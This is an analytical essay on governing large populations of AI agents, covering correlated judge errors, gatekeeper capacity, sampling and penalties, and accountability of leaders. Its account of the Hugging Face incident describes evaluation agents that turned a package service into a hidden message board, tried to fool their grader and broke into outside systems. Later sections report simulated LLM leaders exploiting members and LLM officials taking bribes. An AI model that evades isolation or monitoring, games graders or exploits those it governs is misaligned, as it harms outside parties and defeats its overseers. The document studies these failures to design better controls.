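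The average correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.36. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8, independent votes. The panel of nine was unanimously wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no method of counting the votes could have found the right answers to them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

A panel sometimes outvotes a judge that has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a panel of fifteen models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting can still be worthwhile, though it adds much less than the number of voters suggests. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any of its members.

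Using models from different families may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found the same pattern in one dataset and a small difference in the opposite direction in another. A designer should test candidate judges on cases with known answers and measure how often they fail together. Checks that don't use a language model, such as a meter or a fixed spending limit, are more likely to fail for different reasons.

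Different language models may also give similar answers to questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity.

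Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy to pass. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when the ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs of answers scored above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues use as a sign of repetition. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. However, better prompts made the answers more varied.

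The studies of wrong answers are therefore better evidence that safeguards will fail together. The dispute over open-ended answers matters more for tasks such as drafting rules or thinking of ways an agent might evade them.

Distributed governance has the same weakness. If thirty agents vote on whether a neighbour broke a rule, and their errors are as correlated as those within a family in *SynthAVE*, their votes are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes. With the correlation across families, they are equivalent to about 2.8. Judging a breach differs from labelling products, so the real figures could be quite different. Shared errors also make the Byzantine thresholds discussed earlier harder to meet.

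### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents had turned a shared internal service for supplying software packages into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

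Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had read that the grader would check how they obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader. But OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. Hundreds of agents acted on this false belief, and sharing information spread it instead of correcting it.

Nearly all the agents ran on the same internal research model. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. However, agents mostly found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, as Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, so the other agents in the evaluation might have behaved better.

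The agents put some limits on each other by developing conventions for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner through a system the agents had broken into, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. Wijk and colleagues identified one agent that refused to take part at all, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that declined because the attack was unethical.

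But peer pressure also encouraged misconduct. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code but ran it after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. A few agents considered alerting a human, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried. By contrast, in DeepMind's research swarm, where agents had a channel for complaints, nearly a quarter of them protested.

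All three kinds of failure affected OpenAI's controls:

- **Monitoring was absent.** OpenAI had software that could read agents' written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it did not run this software on the evaluation. The agents carried on unwatched, so in effect the system failed open.
- **People made the wrong call.** OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June, during an earlier evaluation. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.
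- **The agents took over part of the barrier.** They gained administrator access to the package service in June. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, and they gained that access again on 13 July.

The package service was the most important weakness. OpenAI had other barriers, including network controls that blocked one agent when it tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through the package service, which had internet access so that it could download software. Two barriers that each fail independently once in 100 attempts will both fail only once in 10,000, but if both trust the same service, an agent that compromises it gets past both at once.

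In its report, OpenAI similarly recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, and warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. The controls also need protection from the agents, which may attack them.

OpenAI owned every agent and could have stopped them all, but nobody with that power was watching this evaluation closely enough to use it. The incident therefore should not count as a defeat for central governance. OpenAI claims that the monitoring software it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it is based on tests that OpenAI itself ran after the event. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

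The incident also wasn't a fair trial of distributed governance, because nobody had asked these agents to enforce rules on one another or given them the power to expel a member. But it does show that agents that can communicate and coordinate won't necessarily enforce the rules people care about. The agents didn't end the attack themselves. Many stopped running on 12 July, apparently because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

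The investigation itself was not fully independent of the agents it studied. Its roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked its work by hand where they could, but a second analysis by an unrelated model would have been a useful safeguard.

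OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In the most severe cases, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty in these cases should therefore lead to a pause, whereas in June the agents were left running after an uncertain alert.

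A population of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. In the first three hours of the July message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 200 every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm would then stop the agents before anyone could check it.

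## Working out whether governance keeps up as the population grows

A governor that works well with thirty agents may fall behind with three hundred, even if nothing breaks and nobody attacks it. To predict whether it will, a designer needs to know how the governor's work grows with the population and how much of that work it can safely skip.

### Actions, pairs and totals

Suppose each agent takes 100 actions an hour and the governor checks them all. If the population grows tenfold, so does the number of checks, and the operator can keep up by adding machines in proportion. But the number of possible pairs among $n$ agents is $n(n-1)/2$, so it grows about a hundredfold.

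| Agents | Actions per hour | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 435 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 44,850 |
| 3,000 | 300,000 | 4,498,500 |

Agents need to be checked in pairs as well as individually, because two agents can each follow the rules while their combined actions break one. Comparing every agent's record with every other's quickly becomes impractical as the population grows. Checking larger groups is harder still, since 300 agents form about 4.5 million groups of three.

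Few rules require this. If a rule limits a total, such as the heat that all the flats draw before seven, the governor can keep a running sum and update it once per order. Most agents also deal with only a few others. If each of 3,000 agents can affect only five others, the governor has at most 15,000 pairs to watch instead of 4.5 million. Restricting which agents can reach each other's files and messages may therefore save more work than a faster governor would.

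### When every action waits for approval

A gatekeeper has to approve each action before the agent takes it, so a shortage of capacity causes delay. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and the gatekeeper can handle $\mu$ per hour, a standard queueing formula gives the average time between a request and its answer:

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The formula also assumes that check times vary in a particular random pattern, with some checks taking much longer than others. Suppose the gatekeeper can handle 1,000 checks an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Five agents send it 500 requests an hour and wait 7.2 seconds on average. Nine agents send 900 and wait 36 seconds. With ten agents, requests arrive as fast as the gatekeeper can answer them, and the formula gives no finite wait.

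In practice, an agent waiting for approval usually can't send its next request, so the queue stops growing and the agents slow down instead. If 500 agents shared this gatekeeper, each could take only two actions an hour.

Rejections add to the load. If the gatekeeper rejects half of all requests and the agents keep resubmitting, each action needs two checks on average, and five agents are enough to use up the gatekeeper's capacity. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* reports an extreme case in a design that imitates the government of Tang China, where a review office could send a plan back to the planners. When the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. With another model, MiniMax M2.5, the same design needed only 5.9 steps per task. An operator should therefore measure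 how often its agents fail a check before estimating how many a gatekeeper can serve.

Agents may also respond to delay by sending requests more often. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. A gatekeeper needs to limit how often each agent can ask, or repeated requests may use up its capacity.

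Operators can easily add software checkers, for instance by placing a local controller beside each agent, but adding people is harder. Suppose 500 agents take 50,000 actions an hour and the gatekeeper refers 1% of them to a person. At two minutes per decision, the operator needs at least 17 reviewers on duty. With only five, the gatekeeper would have to refer no more than 0.3% of actions, or the reviewers might start approving requests they hadn't read.

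### Checking a sample

A governor doesn't need to check everything if it can punish what it finds. The economist Gary Becker made this argument in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment*. Let $g$ be what an agent gains from a breach, $p$ the chance that the governor checks the action, and $F$ the fine. An agent that cares only about its expected earnings will comply if

$$pF > g$$

An agent gains 1.8 by overdrawing its quota on the shared service. With a fine of 90, the expected penalty equals this gain when the governor checks 2% of actions, so a rate slightly above 2% deters the breach. At 2%, a governor that can make 1,000 checks an hour can cover 50,000 actions an hour, or 500 agents taking 100 actions each. If it had to approve every action instead, it could handle only nine agents without the queue growing indefinitely.

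The checks must be unpredictable, since an agent that knows when the next check is due can follow the rules until that check is over. They must also be accurate. If a check detects only 80% of the breaches it examines, the governor has to check 2.5% of actions, and 1,000 checks then cover 400 agents.

If the population grows to 5,000 agents and the number of checks stays the same, the fine has to rise to 900. Raising the fine takes no extra machines, but it makes mistakes more harmful. If one check in 1,000 wrongly finds a breach, the governor fines one innocent agent an hour on average, and each fine equals ninety rounds of honest income on the shared service. Some owners might reasonably refuse to join a population with penalties like that, even if they never intended to break a rule.

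Sampling also lets the operator estimate how common breaches are, and the accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the number of checks. If 1% of actions break a rule, 1,000 random checks will usually give an estimate between 0.4% and 1.6%, whether the agents took 50,000 actions or 50 million.

Sampling is especially useful when many agents run on the same model, because they tend to behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 such agents started working on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. If a bad habit spread through a population like this, it would probably appear in the sample within an hour. But an agent that breaks a rule only once has about a 98% chance of escaping notice.

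### Breaches that a fine won't deter

Random checks are a poor safeguard against permanent harm. If an agent deletes records worth 500,000, a fine of 90 doesn't restore them. The governor should therefore review such actions before they happen and sample the rest. If 1% of the 50,000 actions could do permanent harm, reviewing them uses 500 of the 1,000 checks. The other 500 cover only about 1% of the remaining actions, so the fine for ordinary breaches has to double to about 180.

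A fine also has no effect beyond what the agent can pay. If each agent has a deposit of 50 and its owner can abandon the agent without further loss, the largest effective fine is 50. The governor must then check 3.6% of actions, and 1,000 checks cover only about 277 agents. Larger deposits, or an identity registry that lets the governor pursue the owner, would allow the same governor to handle more agents.

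Some agents don't respond to penalties. An agent may have no goal that a fine affects, or a malicious document may have taken control of it. Others may not believe the threat, as happened in DeepMind's research swarm. A fine can still influence the owner, who may repair or withdraw the agent, but owners react much more slowly than software.

The governor can suspend an agent when it detects a breach. If the governor checks 2% of actions, an agent that breaks a rule every time it acts will take 50 actions on average before it is caught. At 100 actions an hour, that is half an hour of misconduct. If an agent could do serious damage in that time, the governor needs to check more often or prevent the action.

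### The cost of agreeing without a governor

Agents that govern themselves can share the monitoring easily. If 500 agents each check two random actions an hour, they make the same 1,000 checks in total, and each new agent adds two more. Some agents will have an incentive to skip their checks, but the group can test them by planting breaches for them to find.

Agreeing on what to do about a breach takes more communication. In the classical methods for reaching agreement despite Byzantine faults, every participant sends its view to every other. One round among $n$ agents takes $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 870 for 30 agents and 249,500 for 500, and most methods need several rounds.

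The agents can send fewer messages by voting on many actions at once. If the 500 agents hold one round of voting per minute, each receives 499 votes a minute, or about eight a second. Ordinary software can count signed votes at that speed, but having a language model read each one would be extremely expensive. A designer should therefore let the models decide how to vote and leave the counting to ordinary software.

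A committee reduces the number of messages further. Suppose the agents draw 20 members by lot to judge a case. The members exchange 380 messages in a round, and each member then reports the result to all 480 agents outside the committee. The total is 9,980 messages, or about 4% of the number needed for a full vote.

However, a small committee is easier to corrupt. Without signatures, participants can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, so the full population can tolerate 166 faulty agents but the committee only six. If 100 of the 500 agents are faulty, about one in twelve randomly chosen committees will contain seven or more of them. With a committee of 100, the chance of having too many faulty members is well below one in a thousand, but the number of messages rises to about 50,000.

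Committees also recentralise power. While a committee is sitting, an attacker needs to control only seven of its members instead of 167 agents. Drawing a new committee at random for each case limits this danger, but whoever runs the draw must be honest, because they could largely determine the verdicts by choosing the members.

Sampling and committees work well together. If 1% of the 1,000 hourly checks reveal a breach, there are ten cases to judge each hour. Full votes on all ten would take about 2.5 million messages per round, while committees of 20 would need about 100,000.

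### Measurements on teams of language models

Several studies have compared centralised and decentralised structures with real language-model agents, but most are about orchestration rather than governance. The four largest comparisons below measured how well agents completed tasks, not whether they complied with rules, so they are mainly useful for estimating how much coordination reduces a team's performance.

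Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most careful of these comparisons. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors.) They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same while the structure of the team changed:

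- A **single agent** did everything.
- **Independent** agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them.
- A **centralised** team had an orchestrator that assigned work and checked the results.
- A **decentralised** team debated until it reached a consensus.
- A **hybrid** team had an orchestrator but also let the other agents talk to each other.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification in the agents' records |
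|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work came from coordination failures. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. Kim and colleagues put the number of failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the success rates in the table imply about 1.2 at most. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict performance on its own once they accounted for their other measures. The figures therefore only weakly support the claim that a central checker prevents serious errors.

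The type of task mattered much more than the averages suggest. In financial analysis, the centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the firm's operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One task needed only three steps: looking up a recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. The centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which used up its budget without helping.

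Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, this threshold correctly predicts the effect of teamwork in 94% of cases on two of the task sets. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule there, not a universal principle. The newest models they tested were of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, so stronger models may already have passed the threshold on many of these tasks.

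*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* tested a wider range of structures, all based on historical governments. The table gives the average scores of a single agent and five of the seven institutions on 23 short tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Tang China: planners and one review office | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
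| Edo Japan: domains that work in parallel | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Mongol Empire: a chain of specialists | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| United States: five separate reviews | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Athens: one proposer and seven voters | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

A different institution came first with each model, and the Tang design was best with MiniMax and worst with Gemini. The paper claims a gap of more than 57 percentage points between the best and worst institution on one model. With MiniMax, that gap is between the Tang design and a single agent, while the best and worst institutions differ by 45 points. With the other two models, the gap between institutions is about 60 points.

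These large differences may not be reliable, since each score comes from one run and a single task is worth more than 4 points. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the best and worst arrangements were only 8 to 12 points apart. The results are a good reason to test a structure with the model that will use it, but they don't justify preferring any of these governments.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference in how much text agents had to read. Besides the hospital task described earlier, they had groups check factual claims, giving each agent one piece of evidence. The best instructor-led group was right 86.9% of the time and used about 2,100 input tokens. The best self-organised group was right 86.4% of the time but used about 30,100, because its agents decided for themselves when to speak and whom to address. On the hospital task, the same freedom led to almost ten rounds of discussion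 and about 348,000 input tokens, and accuracy was only 50.8%.

By contrast, the centralised and decentralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested needed almost the same number of turns. An instructor seems to save effort by keeping the discussion short, but an orchestrator that checks everyone's work may not shorten it. A self-organised group could get some of the same benefit from a fixed speaking order. On the hospital task, one such group came within a percentage point of the best instructor-led group, but used about 6,500 input tokens, compared with 4,900 for the instructor-led group.

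*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, 2025) is the study closest to governance. Three agents answered 50 reading-comprehension questions by classifying each question, finding an answer and summarising it. Under "centralised" governance, the system checked only the final answer, which took 22.0 seconds per question. Under "distributed" governance, each agent checked its own output and tried again if the output failed, which took 102.4 seconds. A hybrid that skipped some checks when confidence was high took 20.9 seconds.

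Answer quality was similar in all three, although a language model grading the results rated the distributed version's reasoning as more transparent. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee attribute the longer time to the additional checks and retries. A central governor that checked every step would probably be slow too, so the comparison is better evidence about how often to check than about who should do it. The agents also never checked one another, and the checks were for relevance and completeness, not rule breaches.

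All of these teams were small. The largest that Kim and colleagues tested had nine agents, and their formula implies that doubling a team's size more than triples the number of turns it takes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building software used the fewest tokens per agent with around eight agents, and that larger teams used more.

There is less evidence on governors that restrict agents. Pernpeintner and Oesterle and their colleagues tested two such governors, and both did worse with more agents. But these governors had to learn their rules from experience, so a governor with fixed rules might scale better.

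Anthropic tested larger groups, in which 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game together. Each agent proposed changes to the shared code, which the group could then merge into the main version. The share of changes merged fell as groups grew, and the drop was steep for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

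Telling the agents that one of them was the chief executive and that the rest should take assignments from it made little difference to the results, and changing the model had a much larger effect. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by staying out of each other's files, which left few pairs of agents that could conflict. Only the agents on Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still merged most of their work.

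## Keeping whoever governs under control

As a population grows, its governor can spread its expenses over more agents, but it also has less to lose from mistreating any one of them. A governor can also abuse the powers that make it useful. If it can fine an agent for overdrawing its quota, it can also fine an honest agent or sell exemptions. Aeon's *Institutions are how we scale up cooperation among millions* introduces the problem with the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. A fishery that appoints monitors to prevent overfishing still has a cooperation problem, because it has to stop the monitors from taking bribes.

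Freedom to leave is the simplest protection. A governor that mistreats its members may lose them and whatever they contribute. How well this works depends on the size of the group.

### Why leaving works less well in a large group

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues study this protection in a model where agents can hand their decisions to a *centre*. The centre is one of the agents, but those who hand it their decisions depend on it much as they would on an outside governor.

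Each group pays a fixed fee per round, which its members share equally. Suppose the fee is 1. An agent on its own pays all of it, while each member of a group of $m$ agents, including the centre, pays $1/m$. Each delegate also loses 0.6 per round because it has given up control of its own decisions. Joining is therefore worthwhile if

$$\frac{1}{m} + 0.6 \le 1$$

This requires $m$ to be at least 2.5, so the smallest attractive group has three members. In general, $m$ must be at least $\kappa/(\kappa-\ell)$, where $\kappa$ is the fee and $\ell$ is the loss from giving up control.

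Larger groups are even more attractive, because each member pays less. But they also give the centre less reason to behave well. The centre can exploit a delegate by taking 0.4 from it in every round, and the delegate cannot leave until the end of an *epoch*, which lasts five rounds. Suppose an exploited delegate always leaves at that point and nobody takes its place. The centre's share of the fee then rises by

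$$\frac{1}{m-1} - \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}$$

After each round, there is a 99% chance of another. Exploiting one delegate for a whole epoch is therefore worth 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or about 1.96. The centre starts to pay the higher fee in the next epoch and keeps paying it for as long as the rounds continue, so its expected loss is

$$\frac{0.99^5}{1-0.99} \cdot \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \approx \frac{95.1}{m(m-1)}$$

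| Group size | Rise in the centre's fee per round | Expected loss from one departure | Gain from exploiting one delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 15.85 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.96 |

A selfish centre therefore has a reason to exploit someone only when the group has eight or more members. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group *accountable* if the threat of departure is enough to deter its centre.

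If every group must have between three and seven members, thirty agents need between five and ten centres, one for each group. No single centre could be accountable to all thirty. Under these assumptions, only polycentric governance gives every agent a group worth joining and a centre with no reason to exploit it.

Exploitation may go unnoticed, or the delegate may stay anyway. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that exploitation leads to a departure, $d$ the amount the centre takes per round, $\delta$ the chance of another round and $L$ the number of rounds in an epoch. The largest accountable group is then the largest $m$ for which

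$$m(m-1) \le \frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,\delta^L}{d\,(1-\delta^L)}$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about $48.5\alpha$. If exploitation leads to a departure only one time in five ($\alpha = 0.2$), the right-hand side falls to 9.7, and the largest accountable group has three members. The thirty agents would then need ten centres with two delegates each.

The length of the epoch matters just as much. A centre could be accountable to a group of up to 16 if delegates could leave after every round, but only up to three if they had to stay for 20 rounds. If a delegate loses 0.9 instead of 0.6 by giving up control, no group size works, because a group needs at least ten members to be attractive and the centre is still accountable only to groups of seven or fewer.

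Larger groups can survive even when their centres exploit delegates. In a group of thirty, a delegate who is exploited half of the time loses about 0.83 per round on average, which is still less than paying the full fee of 1 alone. A group's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its centre behaves well.

### What happened when language models led the groups

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game with 30 agents on GPT-6 Luna, a small model, and told each agent to maximise its own payoff. They ran five pairs of 20-epoch simulations. In each pair, all the agents began under a single centre in one simulation and on their own in the other. Exploited delegates always had to leave at the end of the epoch, so $\alpha$ was 1.

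An epoch counted as polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven agents. All ten runs became polycentric at some point, and 117 of the 200 epochs met the definition.

| | Started under one centre | Started independently |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of delegate-rounds with exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the total gain from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

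In the runs that began under one centre, the centres took more than the whole gain, so delegates as a group would have done better alone. Delegates did better when everyone began independently, but they still kept only 8.1% of the gain. There were only five pairs of runs, so this is at best weak evidence that the starting point matters.

The groups were also unstable. They grew (some reached 14 members), exploited their members, lost them and formed again. Agents spent less than 30% of their time in groups of the size that should have kept them safe.

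Even in those groups, the centres did not behave as the theory predicts. Luna began exploiting at least one more delegate in 20.8% of decisions in groups of three to seven, which were supposed to be accountable. The rate was higher in larger groups, as expected, at 28.0%.

### When the centre can find new members

The calculation assumes that nobody replaces a delegate that leaves. But in the simulations, centres could recruit other agents, and a delegate that had left could later rejoin.

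If the centre of a group of seven exploits one delegate, loses it, and finds a replacement after one more epoch, it gains about 2 from the exploitation and pays only about 0.12 in extra fees. Even in a group of three, the extra fees are only about 0.8. If centres can fill a vacancy that quickly, any group large enough to be attractive is too large to hold its centre accountable.

The place would have to stay empty for about 14 rounds to deter the centre of a group of three, and about 200 rounds for a group of seven. The simulations lasted only 100 rounds. A rule that delays filling vacancies could therefore help small groups, but it would be impractical for larger ones.

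A more capable model took more advantage of this. The researchers showed GPT-6 Sol the situations that Luna's centres had faced, without showing it what Luna had done. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8% of the 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8% for Luna. The two models were almost equally willing to volunteer as a centre, so willingness to lead was a poor guide to how an agent would treat its members.

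In the 440 cases where Sol exploited a delegate and Luna did not, Luna's written explanations were mostly about the higher fees that would follow from losing members, while Sol's more often mentioned that new or returning members would replace those who left. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that these explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. Sol also judged situations that Luna's behaviour had produced, so the comparison doesn't show how a population of Sol agents would develop.

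Competition between centres helps less if they all treat their members the same way. A delegate gains little by moving from one exploitative centre to another, and centres that run on the same model may well make similar decisions. An agent can't leave if its owner also runs the governor, so the option to leave mainly protects agents in federations and open environments.

### Leaving together, or voting

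Members can do almost nothing to control the centre by leaving individually, but they can deter even the worst exploitation by leaving together. Suppose the centre of a group of thirty exploits all 29 delegates for one epoch. It gains about 57, but if they all leave for good and it has to pay the full fee alone, its expected loss is about 92.

The threat of leaving works only if members know how the centre treats others. In the simulations, agents saw only their own treatment. A public record of each centre's conduct would let members leave before the centre mistreated them too, although they would also need another group to join. The threat would be much weaker if the old centre could join a new group or find 29 new delegates.

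An election can produce a similar result without anyone leaving, because it removes the leader from office and keeps the group together. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim, the simulation in which agents share a fishery or another resource that regrows. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Four candidates propose policies for using the resource.
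2. The other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
3. All the agents privately decide how much to harvest.
4. The leader sees what everyone took and publishes a report.
5. The agents discuss the results and reflect on what to do next.

Faulkner and colleagues compared elected leaders with fixed leaders and with groups that had no leader. They report that elected leadership increased the group's welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% across several high-performing models. Some candidates cared mostly about the group, while others cared about themselves or wanted to do better than everyone else. Voters most often chose candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward.

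These leaders had little power to abuse. They could propose a policy but could not fine or expel anyone, and each agent still decided how much to take. The elected enforcers among the Ugandan farmers discussed earlier could impose penalties, so that experiment comes closer to testing an elected governor. The result for language models is better evidence that agents can choose good advice than that elections can restrain a leader with real power.

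Only the leader saw the harvest figures immediately, so it could publish a false report to hide its own overfishing or make its policy look successful. Rival candidates could challenge the report in later cycles, when earlier figures became available. A real election would work better if someone other than the leader published the figures before the vote.

A kind leader may not always be effective, either. Faulkner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slumbers and colleagues in which less altruistic agents were generally better at keeping a simulated colony alive. The proposed reason was that selfish leaders were better at coercing others into contributing. If so, voters might have to choose between a leader who won't exploit them and one who can make others keep the rules.

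### Oversight that exists only on paper

Members can't always judge a governor for themselves, so institutions often have courts, auditors and legislatures that oversee it. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested whether such arrangements affect how language-model agents use public authority. Agents played ministries, central banks, courts and other bodies in three simulated governments:

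- **Concentrated power.** A small leadership and a central planning body directed most of the economy. The study labels this regime "communist".
- **Parliamentary oversight.** An elected government worked alongside a parliament, a constitutional court, an electoral commission and bodies that represented workers and cooperatives. The label is "socialist".
- **Separated branches.** The executive, legislature and judiciary were formally separate, with independent agencies and an audit office. The label is "US federal".

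A language model that took no other part in the simulation read the transcripts in segments, looking for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and obstructed audits. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model found at least one serious case. Each figure comes from 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Concentrated power | Parliamentary oversight | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
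| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separating the branches did not reliably prevent abuse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, separated branches had twice as many failures as concentrated power, though the difference was only four runs in ten. Among the models that didn't fail almost every time, the parliamentary regime had the lowest failure rates.

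Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails under every structure. Their conclusion fits the results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but is hard to extend to all six models, because the failure rate under parliamentary oversight ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model.

High capability seems unlikely to explain the corruption here, though they also suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure. The 4B Qwen model had severe corruption in every run of every regime, while the larger 9B model had it in only half of its parliamentary runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had none in that regime.

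The regimes differed in too many ways to tell which feature helped. They had 21, 23 and 28 agents respectively, with different jobs and economic systems. A run counted as a failure if it had even one bad segment, so longer transcripts had more chances to fail. The political labels could also have influenced the agents, but GPT-5 mini showed broadly the same pattern of failures when the researchers removed the labels. A comparison with 200 human-rated segments suggests the judging model missed some abuses, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

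The study also tried lighter safeguards, such as a charter in the agents' memory that banned bribes and collusion. These safeguards helped in some settings but did not consistently prevent severe failures. Designers should therefore test whether an oversight body stops abuse, as well as whether it has the authority to do so. A language model asked to supervise other models may also shield them, so people need some way to check its reports.

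### One authority or several?

People keep control of an agent population only if someone can stop the agents, change their rules, and answer to outsiders the agents harm. Different people may hold these powers. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could have stopped every agent, while Hugging Face could only lock them out of its own systems.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for giving all authority to a single sovereign. He thought people would live in constant conflict without one, and that dividing the sovereign's powers between rivals would bring the conflict back. In an agent population, a single authority has some practical advantages. It can act without waiting for anyone's consent, and it can't give agents two incompatible sets of rules. An injured outsider also knows whom to complain to, whereas several bodies that share responsibility can each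 blame the others.

A sovereign is hard to control because nobody has power over it. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Daryl Levinson's book *Law for Leviathan* (2024), describes the strictest version of the theory of sovereignty, in which the state is the only source of law and so cannot itself be subject to law. An agent population with a governor like that would have clear rules but no remedy if the governor broke them.

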